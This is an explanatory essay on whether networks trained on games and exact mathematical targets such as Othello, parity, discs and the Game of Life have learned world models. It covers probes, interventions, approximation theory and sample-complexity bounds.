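# Do Neural Networks Trained on Games and Mathematical Objects Show That They Can Model the World?

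## What is a world model, and why might a mathematical target fail to test for one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of the state of whatever produced a system's data. Stronger senses of the term also require a representation of how that state changes. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In a board game, it is the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. It is hard to tell whether neural networks form such representations without anyone building them in, because nobody can write down the true state of the world behind a web page. Researchers have therefore turned to small settings where they know the truth exactly, such as the legal moves of the board game Othello, a street graph, clock arithmetic or points on an orbit. Small networks often do very well in these settings, and the researchers who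 train them often report that they have learned a world model. Critics reply that such objects are easy to approximate from enough samples, so success on them is weak evidence that a network can model the world.

### How a network learns, and how researchers look inside it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, which multiply and add the numbers and apply nonlinear functions to them, to produce another list. The values passed between layers are called activations. A training example pairs an input with the output the network should produce. The training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.

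Suppose a network is trained to tell whether a point lies inside a circle. The target is the exactly defined function, set or rule system that the examples come from, which here is the rule x² + y² ≤ 1. One training example is the point (0.3, 0.4) with the label "inside". If the researcher draws every training point at random from a square that runs from −2 to 2 on each axis, with all parts of the square equally likely, that is the training distribution. The point (50, 3) is out of distribution because it lies outside the square. The rule still labels it "outside", but no training example has directly corrected the network's answer there.

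Many of the experiments in dispute use next-token prediction. The network receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to each token, or item, that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that did come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and moves such as E3 in a network trained on game records. Language models are no longer trained only this way. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) cites Grok 4, which used half its training computation for reinforcement learning, where a model tries sequences of actions and is rewarded for good ones.

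A good score on next-token prediction doesn't show how the network gets its answers. To find out, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a chosen fact from the activations. To probe for what stands on square E4, for example, a researcher runs the network on many games, records the activations and the true contents of E4 at each move, fits a simple function that predicts the contents from the activations, and tests it on new games. The function has to be simple because, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a powerful enough probe could compute the board from activations that merely store the list of moves. Its success would then not show that the network had computed the board. Even a suitably simple probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To test whether the network uses it,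 researchers perform an intervention. They change the activations so that the probe reads white on E4 instead of black, then check whether the predicted moves change as the rules require.

Kenneth Li, the lead author of the best-known Othello experiment, explained probes and interventions with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and, after many games, begins to call legal moves itself. Someone then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged in a grid that matches the current position. This discovery corresponds to a probe. A prankster then rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This corresponds to an intervention, which is better evidence because, until then, the seeds might have had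 no effect on the crow's calls.

### Three things people call a world model

In *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* (2026), Tianren Zhang recalls that prominent researchers on a panel at a 2025 workshop gave substantially different definitions of "world model". Three uses of the term recur in the debate over networks trained on games and formulas.

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a simulator built for planning. It predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action, so an agent can test the action before taking it. We know such a system contains a world model because its designers decide where the model sits and how it learns, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) remark in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*

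People who study language models usually take "world model" to mean an internal representation of state that forms during training, without anyone building it in, and that a probe can read. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define this formally and deliberately leave out any ability to simulate the results of actions. Others look only at outputs, and say a network has a world model if its behaviour fits the true rules. Vafa and colleagues (2024) do this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they check, for instance, whether a network treats two Othello openings as equivalent when they lead to the same board.

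A system can have a world model in one of these senses but not in another. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Its behaviour fits the rules, yet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Conversely, a network may contain something like a map that its behaviour does not depend on. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that they could extract rough locations of cities from a language model's activations. In *Muddles about Models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus passes on a reply from the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who pointed out that some of the cities had landed in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis added that if the language model does not use those positions when someone asks for a distance, they are not functioning as a map. He had not tested whether it uses them,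 but he offered very long odds against it.

Jacob Andreas of MIT sorts models by the questions they can be used to answer, and Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, illustrates his scheme with the solar system. A look-up table contains answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where it will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows tomorrow's positions. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. The claim that a network has a world model of Othello could mean that it has a map, an orrery or a simulator, and evidence that it has a map doesn't show that it has a simulator.

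### From Craik to the quarrel over surface statistics

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed an early version of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He counted the power to predict events among the most fundamental properties of thought. It lets people design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building one and waiting to see whether it collapses. Craik hypothesized that a creature has in its head a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its possible actions, and tries out alternatives on that model before it acts. Such a model need not look like the thing it models. In the extract that Farnam Street reprints, his example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that reproduces the rise and fall of the tide by combining oscillations of various frequencies. But the model must work in the same way as the thing it models, which is a demanding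 standard. A long table of past tide heights might predict next week's tides quite well without meeting it.

Early AI researchers built world models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used one to answer questions about blocks on a simulated table. But according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025), such models could not handle more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given them up, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived the idea because networks could form approximations of their training environments by trial and error.

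Language models made the idea of a world model contentious. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict text accurately learns a compressed representation of the world. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning hold that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Mitchell, who quotes both sides, also reports a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Li's essay contrasts world models with "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that reflects no causal model of the process that produced the text.

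Othello-GPT has been used as evidence in this debate. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, which Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained only on sequences of Othello moves. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Does AI Understand the World?*, called the work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models", which he explained as figuring out what the world is really like. That is a large inference from a network trained on a board game. Researchers still argue from simulated settings. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, argues in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) that the geometry of activations mirrors the structure of the world a network has learned from. The series also draws on language and genomic models, but the first worked example in its opening essay, *The World Inside Neural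 Networks*, is a small network trained on a simulated car on a hill.

### The objection in five steps

The objection to this kind of inference has no canonical text. Its pieces appear in the work of several authors, none of whom should answer for the whole. Put together, they make this argument:

1. The target is an exactly defined object.
2. Neural networks approximate such objects, given enough samples.
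3. One should therefore expect success whether or not the network models anything.
4. The real world is not an object of that kind.
5. So success on the target is no evidence of world modelling.

Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis came closest to making the whole argument in *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (Nautilus, 2019), which attacked the publicity around two studies of planetary motion. One study trained a network to predict the paths of three bodies under gravity. Its examples came from a conventional simulator, started from 10,000 positions. The bodies always had equal mass and began at rest, so two numbers could specify each case. Marcus and Davis compared this to measuring a mountain's height at every point of a 100 by 100 grid, after which anyone can estimate the heights in between. In the other study, a network extracted two parameters from synthetic observations of Mars,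 and reporters wrote that it had rediscovered the Copernican system. The data assumed perfectly circular orbits in a single plane. Marcus and Davis wrote that the network did not identify its two numbers as angles, and that human scientists interpreted them as orbits.

Marcus and Davis's wider verdict on what networks could do for science reflects the state of the field in 2019, but the point about interpolation holds without it. That point does depend on the number of dimensions, as they stressed. The general three-body problem takes ten numbers to specify, and a grid with 100 steps along each of ten axes has 10²⁰ points. The condition "given enough samples" is easy to meet for their mountain but can't realistically be met for a grid that size, so the mountain example does not establish premise 2 in general.

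François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives fuller support for premises 2 and 3. Its chapter *Fundamentals of ML* describes a network as a smooth curve fitted to data. If the training examples cover the range of inputs densely enough, the network can handle a new input by interpolating between old ones, without abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. But Chollet is writing about natural data such as handwritten digits, which vary smoothly from one example to another. In the later chapter *Future of AI*, he says that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums reaches very high accuracy but still makes regular mistakes, because it never encodes the actual method of addition. So Chollet, who gives the best support for the view that dense samples are enough, also thinks that exactly defined rules are the hard case. A defender of premise 2 can answer that the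 premise is only about approximation, so very high accuracy is what we should expect. On that reading, a network that learned a rule exactly would be a surprise, and premise 3 would not cover it.

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science, gives the clearest signed defence of premise 4 in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). He writes that Othello "fundamentally resides in the land of symbols", since two people can play a full game with pen and paper, which is impossible for a physical task like sweeping a floor. He also argues that a list of moves determines the entire board, whereas there is no reason to think that a description in words determines the entire physical world. Li had already conceded something close to this, noting that researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model behind a real language model. Spiegel also holds that a network can predict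 sequences well by using many special-purpose rules instead of a world model. That supports premise 3, though he never says that Othello is an easy target.

Premises 1 to 3 are about learning. A network's success (S) is evidence that it has modelled its target (M) only to the extent that P(S | M) exceeds P(S | not M). Premise 3 amounts to the claim that these probabilities are about equal, because a good enough approximator would succeed without modelling the target. This reasoning does not depend on whether the target is part of the real world, so it would apply equally to a network trained on a dense enough collection of photographs. Premise 4 is about what a world is, and its truth does not depend on how networks learn.

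Either part can therefore fail while the other stands. If a game network passes a test that an approximator without a model would almost always fail, premise 3 is false for that test, and the network has a model of Othello. A critic who accepts premise 4 can still deny that this is a model of a world. Someone else could reject premise 4 and count an Othello board as a world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg let a "world" be any object on which one can define a function, including pairs of numbers in clock arithmetic. Mitchell observes that people form world models of imaginary worlds, such as those of fantasy fiction. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) builds on the view that agents can form their own world models inside well-defined physics simulations. Even if a game board counts as a world, the perfect score of a look-up table for tic-tac-toe is still no evidence of a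 model.

The conclusion also combines two claims. The first, that success is no evidence that the network models its target, follows from premise 3 without premise 4. The second is that success is no evidence that networks can model the real world. Premise 4 does not establish this alone, because one thing can be evidence about another of a different kind. Engineers learn about aeroplanes from scale models in wind tunnels, for example, because they know which properties carry over to the full-size aircraft. The objection needs a further premise, that what networks do with exactly defined objects does not carry over to the rest of the world.

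The plausibility of premise 3 also depends on what "success" means. The premise is most plausible if success means a high score on new cases from the training distribution. If success means that a simple probe recovers the board, or that an intervention changes the moves as the rules require, premise 3 becomes the much stronger claim that networks without a world model would produce those results too. And if a world model is defined by behaviour, a network that obeyed the rules in every possible case would have one by definition, so premise 3 could apply only to success on a sample of cases.

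## How easy is it to learn a circle or a rule from examples?

Premise 2 of the objection is that neural networks approximate exactly defined objects, given enough samples. For the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, we can check part of this with school geometry by writing down a good network by hand.

The network needs only threshold units, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a set value and 0 otherwise. With inputs x and y, a unit outputs 1 for every point on one side of a straight line. The lines of k such units can form the edges of a regular k-sided polygon whose corners are on the circle. Unit j then tests whether x cos θⱼ + y sin θⱼ ≤ cos(π/k), where θⱼ = 2πj/k is the direction its edge faces. A final unit adds the k outputs and outputs "inside" only if the total is k, which means that the point is on the inner side of every edge.

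This network errs only on points inside the circle, in the thin slivers between the circle and the polygon. The polygon's area is (k/2) sin(2π/k) and the disc's is π, so the network misclassifies a fraction 1 − (k/2π) sin(2π/k) of the disc. That is about 2.6% with 16 units and 0.16% with 64, and each further doubling of the units cuts the error to about a quarter. If the test points come from the square that runs from −2 to 2, accuracy is 99.5% with 16 units and 99.97% with 64, because most of the square lies outside the circle.

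The score depends heavily on where the test points come from, though. If they all come from the narrow ring between the circle and the largest circle that fits inside the polygon, the network is wrong about two thirds of the time, because the slivers fill about two thirds of that ring. A polygon with more sides has a thinner ring, but its slivers still fill about two thirds of it. A network can therefore have high average accuracy and still be wrong about most points in a small region.

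Ruling out such places can take a very large number of examples. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) considers targets that some network of a given size computes perfectly. It proves that, for any training method, the number of examples needed to guarantee a small error at every input grows exponentially with the number of input variables and with the number of layers.

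The disc is also a static target, so learning it is a different problem from predicting a point that moves round a circle. Learning the disc also provides a different kind of evidence from finding a circle in a network's activations.

### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The polygon illustrates the universal approximation theorem, a general result from the late 1980s. The theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some network with a single layer of units between input and output approximates the function to within that tolerance over the whole region.

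*Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) proves a simple version for one input between 0 and 1. Each threshold unit raises or lowers the output at one point, so the network's graph is a staircase that follows the curve. If the curve's slope never exceeds M, then M/ε units are enough to keep the staircase within ε of the curve. For a slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 100 units. The disc's label jumps at the edge, so it is not continuous, but a steep ramp can approximate the jump, with errors only in a band that can be made as narrow as one likes.

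The network becomes enormous with more inputs, because the matching construction fills the region with small boxes and each added input multiplies their number, as with the grid points in the three-body problem. Sutherland adds that a different proof would not avoid this, because approximating arbitrary continuous functions requires a network whose size is exponential in the number of inputs.

The theorem also guarantees only that a good network exists, not that training will find it. Finding the best parameters is NP-hard even for a single unit of a common type, so researchers don't expect an efficient method that works in every case. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, are universal approximators too, as Sutherland points out, but people rarely conclude that they can do anything.

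The theorem also doesn't apply outside the region. Suppose we add one unit to the polygon network that outputs 1 when x is greater than 10, and give it a weight of k in the final sum. The new network behaves exactly like the old one on the square from −2 to 2, so no training example from the square can distinguish them, but the new network puts the point (50, 3) inside the circle. Ordinary training can also produce this kind of failure. The essay *Generalized Neurons* describes a network that learned to multiply numbers between −3 and 3 but failed when the range was widened to −12 to 12.

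### How many examples it takes

Learning theory has a neat answer to this when the learner picks from a finite list of candidate rules. Call the list H and its length |H|. Suppose that the true rule is on the list, that the examples are independent random draws from the distribution that also supplies the test cases, and that the learner picks any rule that agrees with every example. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois, *PAC Learning* (2025), give the number of examples that suffices:

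m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

With that many examples, the chosen rule is wrong on at most a share ε of new cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

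One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, here black or white, that all update together in steps. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) covers a family in which a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. Two colours and nine possible counts make 18 situations. A rule is a table giving the next colour for each situation, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is (12.48 + 4.61)/0.01, or about 1,700 examples, where an example is one cell's situation and its next colour. Doubling the number of possible rules would add only about 70 examples.

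That is the best support for premise 2, and it is considerable. But a learner with an error of 1% could still have the wrong table. The two rarest situations in Guo and Liu's experiments each account for about 0.2% of cells, so a learner could get one of those rows wrong and stay well within the limit. Ruling this out requires ε below 0.002, which raises the number of examples to about 8,500. In this small family, learning the exact rule takes five times as many examples as approximating it. The gap can be far wider in general, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that good statistical performance does not imply good performance at exact learning, whether the learner is a transformer or not.

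The bound also depends on the number of candidates, and a neural network chooses among all possible settings of its parameters, which far outnumber the 262,144 tables. One of Guo and Liu's smaller transformers has 165,825 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, the formula gives roughly 370 million examples. Real networks usually need far fewer, so something besides the examples must be narrowing the choice. This is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. Whether a target is easy to learn depends largely on whether the bias favors it.

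### Parity, where examples are plentiful and training fails

The bound takes for granted a learner that can find a rule to fit the examples. For some very simple targets, ordinary training can't.

A parity function is an exact rule defined by a secret subset of d switches. It labels each setting of the switches by whether the number turned on within the subset is odd or even. With 30 switches there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, and the bound gives about 2,500 examples for an error of 1%. Solving for the subset with algebra takes even fewer, because each example is a linear equation about the subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. *The subset parity learning problem* explains that 2d equations, 60 in this case, almost always determine the subset.

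Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tried to teach random parities of d inputs to networks with a layer of 10d units, which is wide enough to represent any of them. Accuracy fell as d rose. With around 30 inputs, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

Parity is hard to learn because the gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would reduce the error fastest, is almost the same for every possible target. Training usually works because a network that is partly right scores better than one that is wholly wrong, so small improvements reduce the error. With parity, the labels from any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that includes 14 of the 15 right switches scores the same as a coin toss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for any architecture,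 the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. At d = 30 the divisor is about a billion, so the gradient barely depends on which subset is secret. *The subset parity learning problem* compares the learner to a treasure hunter with a box that answers "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random.

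This proof works only if the subset is secret and random, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable network can learn the parity of all the inputs. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied fixed subsets, using networks with one layer of a standard kind of unit, standard random starting values and a little noise in each training step. A network with one more unit than there are switches in the subset can represent the parity perfectly, but training makes almost no progress towards it unless the number of steps is exponential in the size of the subset. The constants in their theorem make the bound meaningful only for subsets of hundreds of switches, so the failure at 30 remains an experimental result. They also cite earlier work in which a network could learn any parity because its architecture and starting values were contrived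 to make it carry out the algebra.

Parity is therefore a counterexample to premise 2 as a claim about every exactly defined object. It weakens the claim about Othello much less, because the legality of a move depends on a few lines of squares, and a network that has learned some of the lines will do better than one that has learned none. Parity also doesn't limit what a language model can work out. As *The subset parity learning problem* observes, an advanced model that receives the examples in a prompt may be able to find the subset by reasoning, using mathematics it learned from text.

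### From the Game of Life to unseen rules

Cellular automata are harder to learn than a disc and much easier than a large parity. The best-known one is Conway's Game of Life, in which a white cell turns black if exactly three of its neighbours are black, and a black cell stays black if two or three are. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set the 25 weights of a small network by hand so that it computed one step perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of the same shape from random starting values, each on a million random boards of 32 by 32 cells. Only three learned the rule, although each of the 64 had received about a billion labelled cells, compared with the sample bound of 1,700.

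Larger networks did better, and more than half of them succeeded once they had at least three times as many filters. A later paper, *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), attributes part of the difficulty to the shape of the rule, which switches on at two or three neighbours and off again at four. It finds that networks learn a single step much more easily when their units apply a nonlinear function that suits this shape.

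Guo and Liu made the task harder by varying the rule. Their worlds are grids of 8 by 8 cells whose opposite edges join. A network receives eight successive frames and has to produce the next eight. Such a long prediction, in which later frames depend on the network's own earlier ones, is called a rollout. They split the 262,144 rules at random into a half for training and a half for testing, and tested at four levels:

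- **Level 1:** the rule is always the Game of Life.
- **Level 2:** the rules come from the training half, with new starting positions.
- **Level 3:** the rules come from the unseen half, so the network has to infer each rule from the eight frames.
- **Level 4:** the rules are again unseen, and the frames omit a situation that the continuation needs.

A network can still solve level 4 because the rules there obey an extra constraint. When three or four neighbours are black, a black cell and a white cell must have opposite outcomes. A network that has learned this can fill in the missing row by reversing the outcome of the row with the same number of black neighbours and the opposite cell colour. At levels 2 and 3, by contrast, Guo and Liu kept only test cases in which the frames show every situation that the continuation needs. Without that filter, a third of the cases would have had more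 than one possible answer.

A rollout counts as correct only if all 512 predicted cells, 64 in each of eight frames, are right. The table gives the percentage of correct rollouts, averaged over three training runs. The convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position on the grid. The diffusion model starts from random noise and refines all eight future frames together.

| Network | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
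|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 10.0 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 100 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 100 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
| Diffusion model | 24.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The convolutional network and the transformers completed every test rollout of the Game of Life. Dense sampling of boards can't explain this, because an 8 by 8 grid has 2⁶⁴ possible boards, about 18 billion billion, and training covers a minute fraction of them. But training covers the 18 situations many times over. The convolutional network has neighbourhoods built in, while these transformers learned which cells are neighbours.

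On unseen rules, the convolutional network predicts 96.3% of cells correctly one step ahead from true frames. But it completes only 18.9% of rollouts, compared with 4.1% for networks that never learned to use the eight frames as evidence about the rule. It scores hardly better on familiar rules, so the main problem is that it infers rules poorly from the frames, not that the rules are unfamiliar. Five times as much training raised the level 3 score only to about 21%.

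Transformers were less predictable. Guo and Liu had registered a prediction that the standard ones would stay near zero on unseen rules, but the four-layer version scored 85.6%. Their prediction that larger transformers would do better was also wrong. At each of the two largest sizes, one run in three never got above the 4.1% floor.

### Why 99.9% of cells is not enough

Much of the gap between the two scores arises because a rollout is perfect only if all 512 cells are right. If each cell is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the whole rollout is right with probability 0.999⁵¹², or about 0.6, so about two rollouts in five contain a mistake. At 96.3% per cell, the same calculation gives about four perfect rollouts in a billion.

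Since the convolutional network completed nearly one in five worlds, its errors must be far from independent, concentrated in some worlds and absent from others. We would expect this if the network had most of the table right and a few rows wrong, because a world in which those rows rarely matter comes out perfect. Guo and Liu found a clear case in an improved convolutional network that was almost perfect on unseen rules. Every run that fell short had failed to form a detector for one of the two rarest situations. Such a network can predict 99.8% of cells correctly without having learned the rule.

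A standard of 512 out of 512 is fair here, though it would be absurd for weather or fluid flow. The rule is deterministic and the frames contain all the evidence needed, so a network that had inferred the rule and applied it would make no mistakes. Per-cell accuracy is also a misleading way to rank how close networks are to that standard. LifeGPT, an earlier transformer design that Guo and Liu retrained on their own data, predicted 99.8% of cells correctly but completed only 64% of rollouts.

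### Three repairs, and who supplies them

Guo and Liu traced the failures to the way information moves through the networks, and changed one link at a time.

A transformer receives the grid as one long line of cells, so it needs some encoding of where each cell belongs. Many language models use rotary positions, which encode how far apart two items are in the line. On a grid with joined edges, this distance is ambiguous because a cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is usually 65 places back, but 57 for a cell in the first column. With this encoding, a two-layer transformer completed 39.1% of Game of Life rollouts, and about 95% of its errors fell on the border. Encoding the row and column separately, with no extra parameters, raised the score to 100%.

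Unseen rules need a different fix. To infer a row of the table, a network has to connect a situation in one frame with its outcome in the next. The standard networks receive both but seldom learn to connect them reliably. When Guo and Liu gave each cell a copy of its neighbourhood from the previous frame, which added 704 parameters, the two-layer transformer rose from 25.8% to 99.9% at level 3. Another design, with about 2,600 parameters, stores each situation alongside its outcome from the start. It completed every level 3 rollout, while the standard transformer, with 6.6 million parameters, did not. Level 4 was harder, and the small design reached only 42.2%. To reach 99.5%, it needed four successive look-ups instead of one and a training score that gave extra weight to the rare cases.

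The diffusion model keeps revising every future frame until the end, so it bases later frames on earlier ones that are still changing. Finishing each frame before starting the next fixes this. It raised the score of a deeper diffusion model trained on the Game of Life from 42.2% to 99.9% without changing any parameters. It made almost no difference on simulated billiards, because a ball's later position can be calculated directly from its current position and velocity, without working through the steps in between.

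Guo and Liu write of the repairs to the transformer that "structure buys reliability, not capability." The people who added that structure already knew that the rule was local and that each frame depended only on the one before. This complicates the objection. A repaired network's success is weaker evidence that networks can learn such structure unaided, but the failures of the unrepaired ones show that success was not guaranteed. It is unclear how well the repairs would work on other systems, since nearly all the evidence comes from small black-and-white grids, and exploratory tests on waves and springs gave mixed results.

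### The sense of "easy" that survives

Exact learning is possible when the examples cover every situation the rule has to handle. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes machines that learned procedures such as reversing a sequence from short inputs and were then tested on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. For each task, the researchers worked out how long inputs must be for a reference procedure to go through every situation it has to handle. All 72 training runs fitted their data, but none of the 21 trained on inputs below that length worked on longer ones. For modular arithmetic, where that length is 15, every run trained on inputs of up to 10 symbols failed and every run trained on inputs of up to 20 succeeded. The same pattern would explain why the Game of Life, with its 18 situations, can be learned in full.

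Other exact results come with special conditions. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that certain networks can learn procedures such as breadth-first search perfectly, but its theory is about infinitely wide networks. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports exact recovery of a universal interpreter, a program that can run any other program. It also notes that ordinary transformers, even with many aids, extend such skills only to inputs two to seven times as long as their training examples, and that their exact accuracy falls quickly as inputs get longer.

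So premise 2 holds in a limited sense. A network can easily be right about most new cases from the training distribution when its inductive bias suits the target and partial solutions earn partial credit. A good approximator should therefore score roughly 96% or even 99.8% per item, whether or not it has learned the rule. This makes premise 3 sound for such scores, but not for every score. Networks with that level of per-cell accuracy often fail to complete rollouts under unseen rules, so approximation alone is unlikely to produce a network that completes nearly all of them.

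## What did networks trained only on game moves learn?

The networks in the Game of Life experiments received the whole grid in every frame, while Othello-GPT receives only a list of squares in the order the players filled them. Anything it computes about the board position has to come from that list.

### Why a list of moves does not show the board

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

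Suppose an Othello game begins E3, D3. Black's disc on E3 turns the white disc on E4 black, and White's disc on D3 turns the black disc on D4 white. Neither E4 nor D4 appears in the list of moves. A disc can change colour many times in one game, but the list doesn't record these changes or missed turns.

Half of the state is easy to recover. Outside the centre, a square is occupied if its name has appeared in the list of moves and empty otherwise. The colours are harder to recover because each capture depends on the colours left by earlier captures.

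### The early experiments, 2022 to 2023

Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations*, represented each move by one of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill, and gave the network no information about how the squares are arranged. They trained one copy on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. The network's most probable next move was illegal 93.29% of the time without training, 5.17% after training on championship games and 0.01% after training on synthetic ones.

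Li and colleagues checked whether the network had memorized whole games by training another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, but the error rate was only 0.02%. The network can't have memorized the sequences it was tested on, although they note that different sequences can lead to the same board.

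Next they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh of the eight layers. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time. An untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, so this comparison is some evidence that the probe doesn't compute the board by itself. But the trained network might only store the moves in a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute.

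The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square, such as a white E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They repeated this at each of the later layers, because the network otherwise restored part of the old position from activations they had not edited. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves and counted every wrong or missing one. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have produced the right moves for these boards from memorized sequences of what usually follows them.

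The failure of the linear probes was unexplained until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of labelling it black or white. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% using the black and white labels.

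The labels matter because of how they are related. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. This is a parity function of two facts, so no weighted sum of them can compute it. A nonlinear probe can compute it, which explains why it succeeded with the old labels.

The new labels also made the interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the activations at each layer, and the network's moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors per case. The average was 0.02 when they erased a disc, which the first experiment had not tried.

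Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that one can get 80% of the board's squares right by noting who placed each disc and ignoring every capture. The linear black-and-white probe gets 74% in Garg's analysis, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. When the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead, the shortcut of ignoring captures gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the shortcut and a perfect score.

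### How the network computes the board

A person who follows a game from a list of moves can update the board after each one. Othello-GPT can't work this way because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, that would take as many layers as there are moves. It has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it must use some kind of shortcut.

In 2024, student researchers in a training programme that Nanda had set up looked for it. According to Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, they concluded that the network combines many separate rules of thumb, each confined to a small part of the board. For example, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a single unit shifts the network's internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's discs.

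This guess is reasonable because A4 is on the edge of the board, and a player who moves there has often captured discs along the row. Such a capture leaves the discs from A4 to D4 the same colour. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, or on whether D4 has a disc. If the move captured discs only along a diagonal, the guess is wrong and other units have to outweigh it. The network gets the board right in almost every position because many such guesses add up to the correct answer.

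Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. They predicted each unit's activity with a decision tree of up to four questions about the position and the last move. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. To test whether the network uses these units as the trees describe, they switched off the units for a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. For squares outside the central 4 by 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its earlier value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of those where a different pattern did. The units therefore have the expected effect, but switching them off usually didn't eliminate the move, and Singh and colleagues infer that the network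 has other mechanisms they missed.

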